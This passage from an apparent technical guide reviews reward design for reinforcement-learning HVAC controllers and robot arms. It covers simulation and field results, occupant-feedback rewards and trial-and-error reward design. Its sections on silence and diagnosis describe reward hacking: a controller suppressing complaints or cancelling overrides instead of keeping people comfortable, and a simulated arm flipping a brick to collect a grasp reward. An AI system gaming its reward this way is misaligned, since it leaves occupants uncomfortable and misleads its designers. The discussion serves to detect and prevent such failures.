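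A low discount factor isn't always harmful. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings for PPO in the data centre, and the ten best all used γ = 0.9. One of the ten changed only γ from their original settings, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9, and the data centre used 1.6% less power. A controller may not need to plan far ahead when the cooling system responds quickly, and nearer rewards are less noisy. It has to plan further ahead in an office where heating must start hours before people arrive.

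Setpoints also make learning harder because many different actions can earn the same reward. If the room is at 21.5 °C, the heating stays off whether the heating setpoint is 18 or 20 °C, so the agent can't tell from the reward how the two settings would differ on a colder day.

Weather often moves the reward more than the controller does. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, researchers trained SAC in three climates and tested each policy in all three:

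| Tested in | Trained in cool climate | Trained in mixed climate | Trained in hot climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | −0.226 | −0.251 | −0.258 |
| Mixed | −0.361 | −0.344 | −0.366 |
| Hot | −0.482 | −0.460 | −0.454 |

Moving a policy to another climate changed its average reward per step by up to 0.26, while choosing a different policy for the same climate changed it by at most 0.03. The differences between policies are still clear over a whole simulated year, because repeated years varied by only about 0.002. But a learning algorithm updates its policy from much smaller samples, which can hide these differences. An engineer can compare two policies on identical weather in simulation, but not in a real building.

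Training on one climate after another didn't solve this. An agent trained in the cool, mixed and hot climates in turn did worse than each climate's specialist, and did comparatively best in the hot climate, where it had trained last. When the researchers reversed the order, it did comparatively best in the cool climate. The agent seemed to forget what it had learned earlier.

The seasonal comfort band also made the task harder to learn. It ran from 20 to 23.5 °C for most of the year and from 23 to 26 °C from June to September. At midnight on 1 June, a room at 21 °C, which had incurred no penalty, became 2 °C too cold. The agent could observe the date, but it had to learn that a small change in one of its 20 inputs moved the band, and 20 years of training contained only 40 such changes. SAC often kept the room below the summer minimum, by up to 2.4 °C. Giving the agent the band's current limits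 as inputs would have made the change easier to learn.

The allowed actions may explain part of the problem. The agent could set the heating no higher than 22.5 °C, half a degree below the summer minimum. It could let the room warm up by cooling less, but it couldn't heat the room into the band. The rule-based controller could, because its published summer heating setpoint was 26 °C. In Ziadi and colleagues' houses, the controller could heat a room up to 23 °C and start cooling at 23 °C, so it could always bring the room back into the band.

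Finally, the data come slowly. Twenty simulated years amount to 700,800 steps. The connector arm could collect that many in under 20 hours.

Most buildings have years of records, and the engineer can use the logged power and temperature to calculate the reward for each step with any weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, trained controllers on fixed sets of such data. The best results were 28.5% fewer temperature violations and 12.1% less power than the baseline controller, though both the buildings and the records were simulated.

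An HVAC controller that learns only from past records needs those records to include some poor decisions. If a schedule has set the heating to 21 °C every morning for five years, the records contain no evidence about any other morning setpoint, and an ordinary learning algorithm may greatly overestimate how well an untried one would work. Algorithms designed for fixed data counter this by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. An engineer who plans to train a controller this way could start varying the setpoints slightly, within the comfort band, a season in advance.

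### Results with the standard reward

The 2024 evaluation found mixed results for learned controllers. It compared the learning algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3 with rule-based control in two buildings and three climates, weighting energy and comfort equally. In the office, no learned controller outperformed rule-based control in any climate. SAC came closest, and used less power than rule-based control in hot weather. The office was simple enough for a seasonal schedule to control well, and the learned controllers also had a narrower range of summer setpoints to choose from.

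In the data centre, TD3 earned more reward than the rule-based controller in all three climates. It saved power by letting the rooms run close to the upper limit of 27 °C. They often exceeded this limit, though in the hot climate by less than 0.7 °C. The linear reward encourages this because the penalty for a tenth of a degree over the limit is small, while staying well below it uses more energy all year. If 27 °C is a firm limit for the equipment, the reward is wrong, and the designer should narrow the band or enforce the limit separately.

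The researchers then varied the weights, using SAC in the office and TD3 in the data centre. Raising the comfort weight from 25% to 50% reduced discomfort more than further increases did. In the office in the cool climate, better comfort took hardly any extra energy. The study's equation uses ω for the energy weight, but its text later uses ω for the comfort weight, so the wording is a safer guide than the symbol for anyone copying these settings. Swapping the weights when the comfort weight is 0.75 would make a degree count as much as 3.3 kW instead of 30 kW.

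Putting all the weight on comfort was no better than a 75% weight for SAC in the hot office and TD3 in the cool data centre. Extra runs of the office agent at 95%, 97% and 99% gave almost the same discomfort, and the researchers concluded that the system had reached its physical limit. Chance differences between training runs could also explain these results. Or the agent may learn nothing inside the comfort band until it drifts out, because the reward there is flat without the energy term.

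In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained SAC for simulated buildings in five cities with an energy weight of 0.1, then recalculated the trained policies' rewards at other weights. As the energy weight rose, the default controls began to score higher than the learned ones at about 0.5 in London and New York, and at higher weights in Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore.

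The defaults explain much of this. They started heating at 12 or 17 °C and cooling at about 37 °C, and in London and Singapore they never cooled. The learned policies mostly improved comfort by using more energy, which raises the reward only while energy has a low weight relative to comfort. The crossing points show the energy weight at which the extra energy use cancels the gain in comfort. They don't show how well a policy trained at the higher weight would do, since it could learn to use less energy.

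The weight of 0.1 also suggests a higher priority on comfort than the reward gave it. Yu and colleagues measured energy per square metre and set both scales to 1, so a degree counted as much as 9 W per square metre. For a building the size of the office, that is roughly 4 kW, or 8 kW if their code follows the absolute values in their printed formula. Both are less than the 10 kW that the office study used with "equal" weights. Comparing energy weights across studies therefore requires knowing the scales and the size of each building.

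Ziadi and colleagues' results show that even a fixed reward doesn't determine the trade-off between energy and comfort. They trained PPO and SAC on the same form of reward, with a linear penalty summed over the eight houses, and compared them with a rule-based controller over a simulated year.

| Controller | Energy use | Time with any house outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 8,330 kWh | 46.6% |
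| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 37.8% |

PPO mainly improved comfort and SAC mainly saved energy. Ziadi and colleagues attribute this difference to the algorithms. They think PPO is cautious because it limits the size of each policy update, while SAC explores near the edge of the band because it gets a bonus for varied actions. But if both had found the best policy for the same reward, they would have earned the same return.

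The median house had 615 degree-hours of discomfort under PPO and 4,513 under SAC, which suggests a difference of roughly 31,000 degree-hours across eight houses. SAC saved 2,092 kWh, which is a good trade only if a degree-hour is worth less than about 0.07 kWh. Sinergym's defaults value it at 10 kWh. Whether the right value is above or below 0.07 kWh, one of the two algorithms learned a poor policy, and the designer couldn't have predicted the result from the weight alone.

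Adding up discomfort across the houses also allowed SAC to leave one of them very uncomfortable. The house with the most people, eight in 16 m², had 10,713 degree-hours of discomfort. Even if it was outside the comfort band whenever any house was, its temperature was off by more than 3 °C on average during those hours. The reward gave a degree of discomfort there the same weight as in a house with three people. Weighting each house by its number of occupants would have increased the penalty for this outcome, and a separate discomfort limit for each house would have ruled it out.

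These savings are relative to simple rules, and Ziadi and colleagues expect smaller gains over a well-tuned PID or predictive controller. The certified policy, with an energy weight of 0.01, is a different controller from the PPO policy in the table, so its safety result doesn't apply to the policy that achieved these savings.

### Real buildings

Few of these controllers have been used outside simulation. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real building.

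One that did, by Silvestri and colleagues, used SAC to control a building that is heated and cooled through its concrete structure, which responds very slowly. They trained the agent on a simple model of the kind shown above, fitted to measurements from the building. In simulation, the agent matched the temperature control of an ideal predictive controller but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

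This is encouraging evidence that training in a simple simulator can carry over to a real building, but it comes from one building in one season, and the gain was in comfort. Predictive control also has real results, including savings of about 10% in an office over two months, so a learned controller has to beat it as well as a schedule.

A building can adopt such a controller in stages. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a design that first only monitors the building, then suggests setpoints, and finally sends them to the existing control loops. The monitoring stage is a good time to check the reward. The engineer can calculate last year's return under the old schedule, find the days that scored best and worst, and ask the building manager whether the ranking is right.

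Measuring the improvement afterwards is harder, because the old and new controllers run in different weeks, with different weather and occupancy. One study reviewed by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues grouped data from similar conditions and compared the controllers within each group. An engineer can also alternate the two controllers every few days, but should exclude data from the first hours after each switch, when the building still holds heat from the other controller's run.

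## Taking the reward from occupants' feedback

A comfort band only approximates comfort. An office at 21 °C can suit someone who has just climbed the stairs and be too cold for a colleague who has sat by a window all morning, but the reward counts both as comfortable. A designer can get closer to the goal by basing the reward on what occupants report or do, but people rarely respond, and silence can mean several things.

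### Predicting comfort from measurements

The usual alternative to a band is the predicted mean vote (PMV), the index from the previous section, which Fanger published in 1970. It estimates the average answer a large group would give on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), with 0 as neutral. A second formula converts it into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

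This gives 5% dissatisfied at a PMV of 0, about 10% at ±0.5 and 26% at ±1. Practitioners usually accept 10%. In an office of 20 people that is two people, and you can't tell from the index who they are.

*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, Manu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case against relying on PMV. PMV assumes steady conditions and fixed metabolic rates, but conditions change during the day, people put on a jumper or open a window, and individuals differ. Field studies have repeatedly found that it mispredicts comfort. In the studies the paper cites, models fitted to individuals were at least 30% more accurate.

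Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers in an occupied house for *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*. They assumed fixed values for the PMV inputs they couldn't measure, such as clothing and activity, so PPD depended only on the indoor temperature. A reward based on this PPD would be another temperature penalty with a different curve, but it is still a reasonable starting point for a building where nobody has voted yet.

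### Votes, overrides, complaints and wearables

| Feedback | What the controller can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in an app | Whether someone wants it warmer, cooler or unchanged | People stop answering |
| Thermostat override | The direction, and the temperature someone asked for | People may not bother, or may turn the dial further than they want |
| Complaint | That someone is very uncomfortable | Rare, and often late |
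| Wearable sensor | Skin temperature and heart rate, continuously | Needs votes to show what the readings mean for that person |

Only the app vote can show the controller that someone is comfortable. The other sources indicate discomfort, except the wearable, whose readings can't be used to judge comfort until someone has fitted a model to them.

An occupant who overrides a thermostat shows dissatisfaction and suggests a better temperature, much as an operator who takes over a robot arm shows that its motion was wrong and suggests a better one. A reward that only counts overrides ignores the suggested temperature. *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning* (2024) describes a line of research that learns people's preferred temperatures from their thermostat changes and adapts the setpoints.

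Occupants could also describe their discomfort in their own words. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, covers a system that passes these descriptions to a regression model or a reinforcement learning agent. The system's developers had not yet connected it to live sensors.

### A reward built from overrides

Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, worked out a complete reward of this kind and tested it on simulated occupants. The occupants prefer 22 °C. In each 15-minute step, the probability that one of them overrides the controller is

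p = ((T − 22) / 3)²

up to a cap, where T is the indoor temperature and 3 °C is the range that sets how quickly people lose patience.

The reward has three parts:

1. **A discomfort cost.** The controller keeps a record of the last 16 steps, or four hours. An override i steps back has a weight of e − e^(i/16), which is 1.65 after one step, 1.07 after two hours and 0 after four. Several overrides close together therefore cost more than the same number spread over a day.
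2. **A bonus for silence.** If the room is occupied and nobody objects, the controller earns a small amount, ε.
3. **An energy term.** A weight, β, sets the balance between energy and comfort.

The discomfort penalty depends on four hours of history, so the reward is Markov only if the controller observes that history as well as the temperature.

Checking this reward by hand, as with the connector, shows that the formula as printed adds no discomfort penalty for a single override that follows four quiet hours. An occupant who turns up the heating at 8:30 and again at 1 pm could be cold every day, yet the formula would not penalize the controller and would give it the bonus for the quiet hours in between. Adding a fixed penalty for every override would correct this fault.

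The simulation compared the trained controller with a rule-based controller and an optimiser:

| Controller | Occupied time outside the comfort band | Mean temperature error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 3.13% | 0.49 °C |
| Optimiser | 0% | 1.60 °C |
| Trained on overrides | 10.24% | 1.82 °C |

The optimiser was the best of the three at staying in the band, which it never left. But its mean error, the distance from the temperature people wanted, was more than three times that of the rule-based controller. The controller trained on overrides did worst on both measures. Its task was harder because it had to infer the preferred temperature from occasional objections, but these results are no evidence that feedback improves comfort.

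### How little one step reveals

Learning from overrides is hard because occupants often don't respond to small errors. Under the override formula, the probability of an override in a given step is (1/3)², or 0.11, when the room is 1 °C from the preferred temperature, and 0.03 when it is half a degree away. Even at 1 °C, the controller therefore gets the same response eight times out of nine as it would at the preferred temperature.

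Occupants wait an average of 2.25 hours before overriding the thermostat when the temperature is one degree off, and nine hours when it is half a degree off. An occupant who is half a degree too cold for an eight-hour working day has a 41% chance of not touching the thermostat that day.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether 21.5 °C is better than 21 °C for this occupant. If the override rate is 0.03 at one temperature and 0.11 at the other, the engineer needs about 142 occupied steps at each to have an 80% chance of a significant result. That takes four and a half working days per temperature, and the occupant's clothing and activity must stay the same throughout. A learning algorithm has to detect the same difference while also trying different setpoints at different hours and in different weather.

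Because of the squared shape, overrides become rarer much faster than the error shrinks as the room approaches the preferred temperature, so the last part of the correction is the slowest. At an error of a tenth of a degree, the expected wait for an override is 900 steps. Occupants don't mind an error that small, so the delay is a problem only if the energy term keeps pushing the controller away from the preferred temperature. It usually does, because the controller is rewarded for saving energy at every step, while an override may not come until the next day.

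### What silence means

Silence can mean that occupants are comfortable, have left, or have given up complaining. An occupancy sensor can detect whether they have left, and Liang and colleagues give the bonus for silence only when the room is occupied. Resignation is harder to detect because it looks the same as comfort in the temperature record.

Suppose the controller considers it equally likely that an occupant is comfortable or is 1 °C too cold, and that comfortable people never override. One time step without an override raises the probability of comfort from 50% to 53%, and four hours without one raise it to 87%. If one cold occupant in five never overrides, because earlier adjustments had no effect or because a colleague objects, four hours without an override raise the probability only to 76%, and a longer wait cannot raise it above 83%.

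More data of the same kind can't solve this. The controller needs a different kind, which it can get by occasionally asking occupants a direct question with "no change" as one of the answers. An answer of "no change" is much better evidence than another silent hour. The designer can also give silence no reward, which leaves the controller with fewer signals but removes the incentive to produce silence by means other than keeping occupants comfortable.

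A controller that earns reward for fewer complaints has many other ways to reduce them. It could let the temperature fall so slowly that people put on a jumper instead of adjusting the thermostat. It could limit its energy cuts to hours when the only people in are those who don't complain. If it can decide how long an override lasts, it could cancel overrides quickly until people stop making them. To learn any of these behaviours, the algorithm only has to try it by chance and receive more reward for it.

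Liang and colleagues' simulations show a mild version of the problem. The measured cost fell slightly when the simulated occupants responded less often, although responding less does not make people more comfortable. A longer complaint form would lower the measured cost in the same way, by discouraging responses.

Some of the protection has to come from outside the reward. A fixed rule can guarantee that every override takes effect at once and lasts for, say, two hours. The engineer should also measure comfort in a way the controller isn't trained on, such as a short monthly survey of all occupants. If complaints fall but the survey results don't improve, the controller has learned to reduce complaints without making people more comfortable.

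### Disagreement, drift and fatigue

People who share a room rarely want the same temperature. Suppose one prefers 20 °C and the other 24 °C, and both follow the override formula. The setting with the fewest overrides is 22 °C, two degrees from each preference. If the second person responds only a quarter as often as the first, that setting moves to 20.8 °C. The controller then gives the first person's preference four times the weight of the second's, although nobody chose that weighting.

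The designer can correct for this by dividing each person's overrides by an estimate of how readily they respond, which again requires asking everyone directly now and then. The correction depends on knowing who made each override, so it can work with an app but not with an anonymous wall thermostat. Even with perfect weights, no single temperature suits both people, so a desk fan or a separate zone may help more than a better reward.

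Preferences also drift with the seasons, clothing and health. The usual remedy is to give old votes less weight, but votes are already scarce, and this leaves less data to learn from. If someone votes twice a week and each vote's weight halves every four weeks, the total weight never exceeds that of about 13 fresh votes, however many years the system runs. Faster decay tracks changes in preference more closely but lowers this limit further.

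Asking more often would help with all of these problems until people stop answering. *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (Tekler, Lei and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of questions by requesting a vote only under the thermal conditions where the answer would be most informative. If a person has said "warmer" every time the room was at 19 °C, asking again at 19 °C adds little, but asking at 21 °C might show where their comfortable range begins.

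They tested this in a simulation of a real building, using preference data from 58 people. The method needed 31% fewer votes than the conventional approach, saved 1.3% more energy and kept thermal satisfaction above 98%. This shows that fewer votes can be enough, but it doesn't show how many requests people will tolerate, because the simulated occupants couldn't get annoyed and stop using the app.

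### Learning a comfort model and using it as the reward

A more general solution to sparse feedback is to split the learning into two stages. First, the designer collects votes along with the conditions at the time and fits a model that predicts how someone would vote. The controller then uses the model's prediction as its reward at every step, whether or not anyone votes. This way, a vote at 21 °C in March can inform the reward at 21.5 °C in April, and the reward varies smoothly with temperature instead of changing only on the rare occasions when someone objects.

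Ihianle and colleagues did this for 14 people, using an existing dataset of votes, wearable readings and local weather. For each person they fitted what they call a comfort oracle, a model that gives the probabilities that the person would prefer it cooler, unchanged or warmer. They tested each model on the last 20% of that person's data. The controller chose a temperature change, a, between −5 and +5 degrees, and earned

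r = w_c × P(no change) − w_a × |a| − w_s × S − w_e × E

P(no change) is the model's estimate, after the adjustment, that the person would want the temperature left alone. S is 1 if the action differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise, E is a proxy for energy use, and the w's are weights. E is itself based on the size of the adjustment, so the reward penalizes a large adjustment twice. In Knox's terms, this is a redundant attribute.

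The models were right about 70% of the time on average, but most votes in the dataset were "no change", so a model can score well by always predicting that. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. One participant's model had an accuracy of 89% and a kappa of 0.00, and several others also had kappas close to zero. These models reflected how often the participants were comfortable but gave almost no information about when they were comfortable.

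The controllers had the same weakness. One trained with Q-learning left the temperature unchanged in about 98% of its decisions. It agreed with the recorded votes 69% of the time, but its kappa was slightly negative. A DQN controller left the temperature unchanged in only 39% of decisions and was better at recognising when people wanted a change, with a kappa of 0.13. With the same inputs, both earned an average reward of 84.4, so the reward gives a designer little reason to prefer either.

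A third controller, a contextual bandit that considers only the immediate reward, earned the highest reward, 89.9. It also had the highest predicted comfort, 0.70 against 0.67 for Q-learning. These comfort scores came from the same models that supplied the reward, so they show only how well each controller scored on those models' predictions, and nobody in the study experienced the conditions the controllers set.

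The data did not allow a stronger test because they lacked indoor air temperatures, thermostat setpoints, the state of the heating and cooling equipment, its power use, and any description of how the buildings warmed and cooled. Ihianle and colleagues therefore call the actions proxy signals, which indicate the direction and rough size of a change. A real heating system might take hours to raise the temperature by three degrees, or be unable to do so, and the dataset can't be used to check what it would cost.

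As with a robot's success detector, training steers the controller towards any conditions that the comfort model mistakenly rates highly. If nobody has voted at 26 °C and high humidity, the model's estimate for those conditions is a guess. The designer can keep the controller within the range of conditions that people have voted on, then widen the range gradually and ask occupants to vote on the newly added conditions. Tekler and colleagues' method of choosing questions suits this well.

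Given the kappa figures, a simpler check before training any controller is to plot each person's predicted P(no change) against temperature. If the curve is flat, the controller can't learn that person's preferred temperature from the reward. The engineer should then collect more "warmer" and "cooler" votes, perhaps by deliberately varying the temperature a little.

### Simulated occupants

Most of this research uses simulated people, because they respond instantly and no real person is made uncomfortable. Lee, He and colleagues (2021) simulated one occupant of a 3 × 3 m private office in *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction*. The occupant arrives between 8 and 9 am, leaves between 4 and 7 pm, and feels cold, comfortable or hot with probabilities that depend on the air temperature. Those probabilities come from a statistical model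 of thermal preference, which the training uses directly.

Such a simulation can test whether an algorithm copes with random feedback and missing sensors, but not whether feedback captures comfort better than a formula does, because a formula generates the feedback. In Liang and colleagues' setup, each occupant makes an average of ((T − 22)/3)² overrides per step at temperature T, up to the cap. The feedback is therefore the squared temperature penalty from the previous section with random noise added. Putting that penalty directly into the reward would give the agent nearly the same information without the noise, so feedback is worth collecting only when the designer doesn't already know the formula.

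The assumptions can at least come from data. For a 2018 thesis on climate control in vehicles, Petre built a simulated user from three rules: how likely people are to change a setting when uncomfortable, which control they use, and what value they choose. The probabilities come from a field experiment with 49 trials. *Reinforcement learning of occupant behavior model for cross-building transfer learning* models how office workers adjust their thermostats and clothing. Compared with collected data, the model's predicted setpoints were off by less than 1.1 °C on average. That is good for a model of human behaviour, but an error of about a degree is as large as the discomfort a controller would be trying to correct.

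Language models can also stand in for occupants. The 2026 review of language models in HVAC describes these "digital occupants" as interesting but confined to research, because nobody has calibrated their answers against real people's thermal preferences. Training on their answers also makes the reward harder to read than a written formula.

### Trials with real people

Few learning controllers have run in buildings with occupants in the loop, as Lei, Zhan and colleagues also note in *A practical deep reinforcement learning framework for multivariate occupant-centric control in buildings*. Zhang and Lam (2018) report one of the longer trials in *Practical implementation and evaluation of deep reinforcement learning control*. They trained an agent in a simulator calibrated with a real office's data, then let it run the office's radiant heating for three months. Occupants sent it their thermal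 preferences through a phone app.

Heating demand was 16.6% to 18.2% lower than under the old rules. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Whole building energy model for HVAC optimal control*, also studied a radiant heating system in an existing office and reported a 16.7% reduction with a probability of more than 95%. But few people used the app in the 2018 trial, which Zhang and Lam list as a limitation. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence about heating than about comfort, and it suggests that a reward based on occupants' votes may receive too few of them.

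Mulayim and colleagues' trial produced even less feedback, but they reported it in detail. They ran a model-based learning controller for 30 days in an occupied house in Indiana, and a predictive controller for another month. Earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes total only 43 days. The occupants had chosen 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C for the rest of the day. The reward subtracted $3 for each degree-hour away from that schedule and $0.15 per kWh, so one degree-hour counted as much as 20 kWh. A separate charge covered peak demand. The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, but the reward did not use their answers.

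| | Constant setpoint | Predictive control | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

The learning controller appeared to save the most energy, though its lead over predictive control was well within the margin of error. Much of its saving came from keeping the house colder, and with that effect removed, the saving falls to 8%.

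The price of $3 per degree-hour should have kept the house warmer, but the controller planned with a simpler internal cost rather than the reward itself. It had copied this cost from the old thermostat's behaviour and adjusted it only gradually towards the reward. The weight on comfort was still rising during the trial, and Mulayim and colleagues suggest that a longer run might have been more comfortable.

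The occupants submitted three discomfort reports in the 30 days. The first came on the second day, when the temperature dropped. The other two came in mid-February, when both the setpoint and the room were at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time of day. A reward based on distance from the stated schedule would have given no discomfort penalty at either of those times in February.

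Three reports are also far fewer than simulated occupants would have produced. The house averaged 1.2 °C below the preferred schedule. For that difference, Liang and colleagues' formula gives an override probability of 0.16 per 15-minute step, so one person who was at home and awake for eight hours a day would have objected about 150 times. Answering a survey takes more effort than turning a dial, and the occupants knew they were in an experiment. These differences explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 50. An agent trained on simulated people and then moved to a house like this one would treat the low number of complaints as a sign that the occupants were comfortable.

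Feedback systems also have technical faults. Failures of outside services or sensors interrupted the learning controller five times, for about seven days in total. If the log records a command as sent but it never reaches the thermostat, the next complaint counts against a setpoint the occupants never experienced. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from the result.

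Some systems can use occupants' feedback without a reward. *Energy-Saving Occupant-Feedback Control Method Under Preferred Air-Conditioner Settings of Occupants* (Yano and Sako, 2024) tests a feedback method on air conditioners in shared Japanese offices in summer and winter. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, 2025) describes a generative AI system that used occupants' comfort feedback to control a working office. The 2026 review rates this line of work as having produced the strongest comfort result from a real building. A system that takes each comment as an input can act on the first one, whereas a system trained on a reward needs many comments before training changes its policy. Without a reward, however, the designer has no returns to compare by hand.

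In an office that does use a reward, votes seem best used only to adjust the target temperature slowly. The controller can train on a penalty at every step for missing that target, as in the previous section. If the temperatures people ask for have a standard deviation of 2 °C around the value that suits the group, 64 votes are enough to estimate that value to within about half a degree, with 95% confidence. Twenty people could supply those votes in a month by each answering less than one question a week.

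## Training, inspecting and revising the reward

Checking a reward by hand shows whether it ranks outcomes correctly, but not what behavior a learner will develop from it, so engineers train a policy, watch how it behaves and revise the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

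A careful version of this loop has five steps:

1. Write a reward and check it by hand.
2. Train several policies on it with different random seeds.
3. Watch recordings of the results, including some failures.
4. Measure fitness on new attempts, without using the reward.
5. Revise the reward, the learner or the environment, depending on what went wrong.

The fitness measurement has to be separate from the training reward because the return also rises when an agent exploits a faulty reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises logging real task metrics separately. For the connector, these could be the success rate, peak force, cycle time and number of damaged parts. For the office, they could be energy use and each zone's degree-hours outside the comfort band.

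Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of reward hacking in 2022, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Two rewards are a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. An engineer can apply the same test to policies saved during training, using the training reward for J₁ and fitness for J₂. Suppose the arm's return rises between two saved policies while its success rate falls from 60% to 45%. The later policy then seems to be worse despite its higher return. But with 20 test attempts per policy, that is a difference of only three successful insertions, so the engineer should repeat the test before changing the reward.

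Choosing the best of several policies also inflates its measured fitness. If eight policies each succeed in half of all attempts and the engineer tests each one 20 times, the highest score will average about 66%. The winner therefore needs another test on new attempts.

### Diagnosing a failed run

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Flat return, no successes | The agent never reaches the goal by chance, or the success detector misses it | Count chance successes, and run a recorded success through the reward code |
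| Rising return, flat success rate | The agent can collect reward without doing the task | Compare the policy's return with that of a recorded success |
| Success with excessive force | The reward omits force or penalises it too lightly | Log the peak force of each attempt, and calculate how much force the reward accepts to save a second |
| One term dominates the sum | The terms have badly matched scales | Log each term separately and compare how much it varies between policies |
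| The reward works with one algorithm only | The designer has tuned it to that algorithm and its settings | Train a second algorithm, and retrain the first with another discount factor |
| The detector reports successes that people reject | The policy exploits an error in the detector | Label a sample by hand, using a second camera |
| Impossible movements in simulation | The simulator has a bug | Reproduce the movement with a scripted policy |
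| Unstable learning, or a policy that ignores its inputs | The code passes on wrong observations or actions | Compare logged readings with true ones, and commanded actions with executed ones |
| Good average comfort, complaints from one zone | The reward averages over zones | Plot discomfort for each zone |

The rows on simulators, observations and actions follow a similar table in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

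A recorded success helps distinguish an incorrect reward from one that is hard to learn. The engineer runs the recording through the reward code and compares its return with the trained policy's. If the policy behaves worse but has a higher return, the reward is incorrect and more training won't help. If the policy has a lower return, the reward already favours the recorded attempt, but the learner hasn't found anything as good. The engineer should then look at exploration, demonstrations or shaping.

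A large reward term can have little effect on which controller scores best. Suppose that, across ten saved office controllers, the energy term totals between −6,000 and −6,200 a year and the comfort term between −400 and −1,900. Although energy makes up most of the penalty, the controllers' scores differ mainly because of comfort. Lowering the energy weight because its total is large would make the reward even less sensitive to energy use.

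### When experts design by trial and error

Booth and colleagues tested how well a reward transfers between learners, using Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid. In this grid, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and fitness is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and at each step the agent became thirsty with probability 0.1. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

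They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these rewards with different settings. With one reward, agents avoided hunger for about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. The rewards' fitness rankings under different discount factors and learning rates were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 human-written rewards, the rank correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward with the most extreme difference scored 232,055 out of a possible million with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method. In 30 further runs, its average scores were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large difference. Random variation between runs probably also lowered the correlations, since each score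 was an average of only ten runs.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Sixteen people (53%) misstated the task in the reward they submitted. For at least one placement of food and water, the policy that maximized their reward kept the agent fed less often than was possible. With food and water close together, only five people's rewards had this fault.

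Most participants (83%) set the reward values by judging how good each state was. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the ranking of states looks sensible.

Adding up the rewards shows why. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, a lucky trip earns 2.7 on the way there and 10 for ten steps of eating, then loses 9 on the walk back thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. With the food three steps away, the same kind of trip earns 0.49 per step, which is more than the agent would earn by staying at the water. The participant needed to compare whole episodes rather than single states.

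Booth and colleagues counted a submitted reward as overfitted to the person's learner if a reward that person had discarded did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. This definition is broad, because participants wanted the best result with their own algorithm and settings, and the test replaced both.

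As their main safeguard, Booth and colleagues propose defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a training setting. For the connector, the first definition could be the undiscounted reward for success with penalties for time and jams. The second could add a potential and use γ = 0.99. The engineer can then change the training reward for each learner and judge every policy by the first definition. Booth and colleagues also suggest reward machines, and methods that split a reward into parts and learn from each part separately. They did not test whether any of these safeguards reduces mistakes.

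The study used one small grid with a known fitness measure. Factory engineers usually have more than an hour, but each attempt takes much longer. The participants tried about four rewards each, which would take about 12 hours of training on the connector arm at three hours per run.

### Faulty rewards that robots exploited

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When both bricks started on the table, the arm never learned from a reward given only for success, so the researchers added rewards for reaching and grasping. One version of the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. For instance, if the code measures the height of the brick's underside, flipping the brick raises that point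 without a grasp. In the published reward, the arm receives 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, which is possible only if the arm is holding it.

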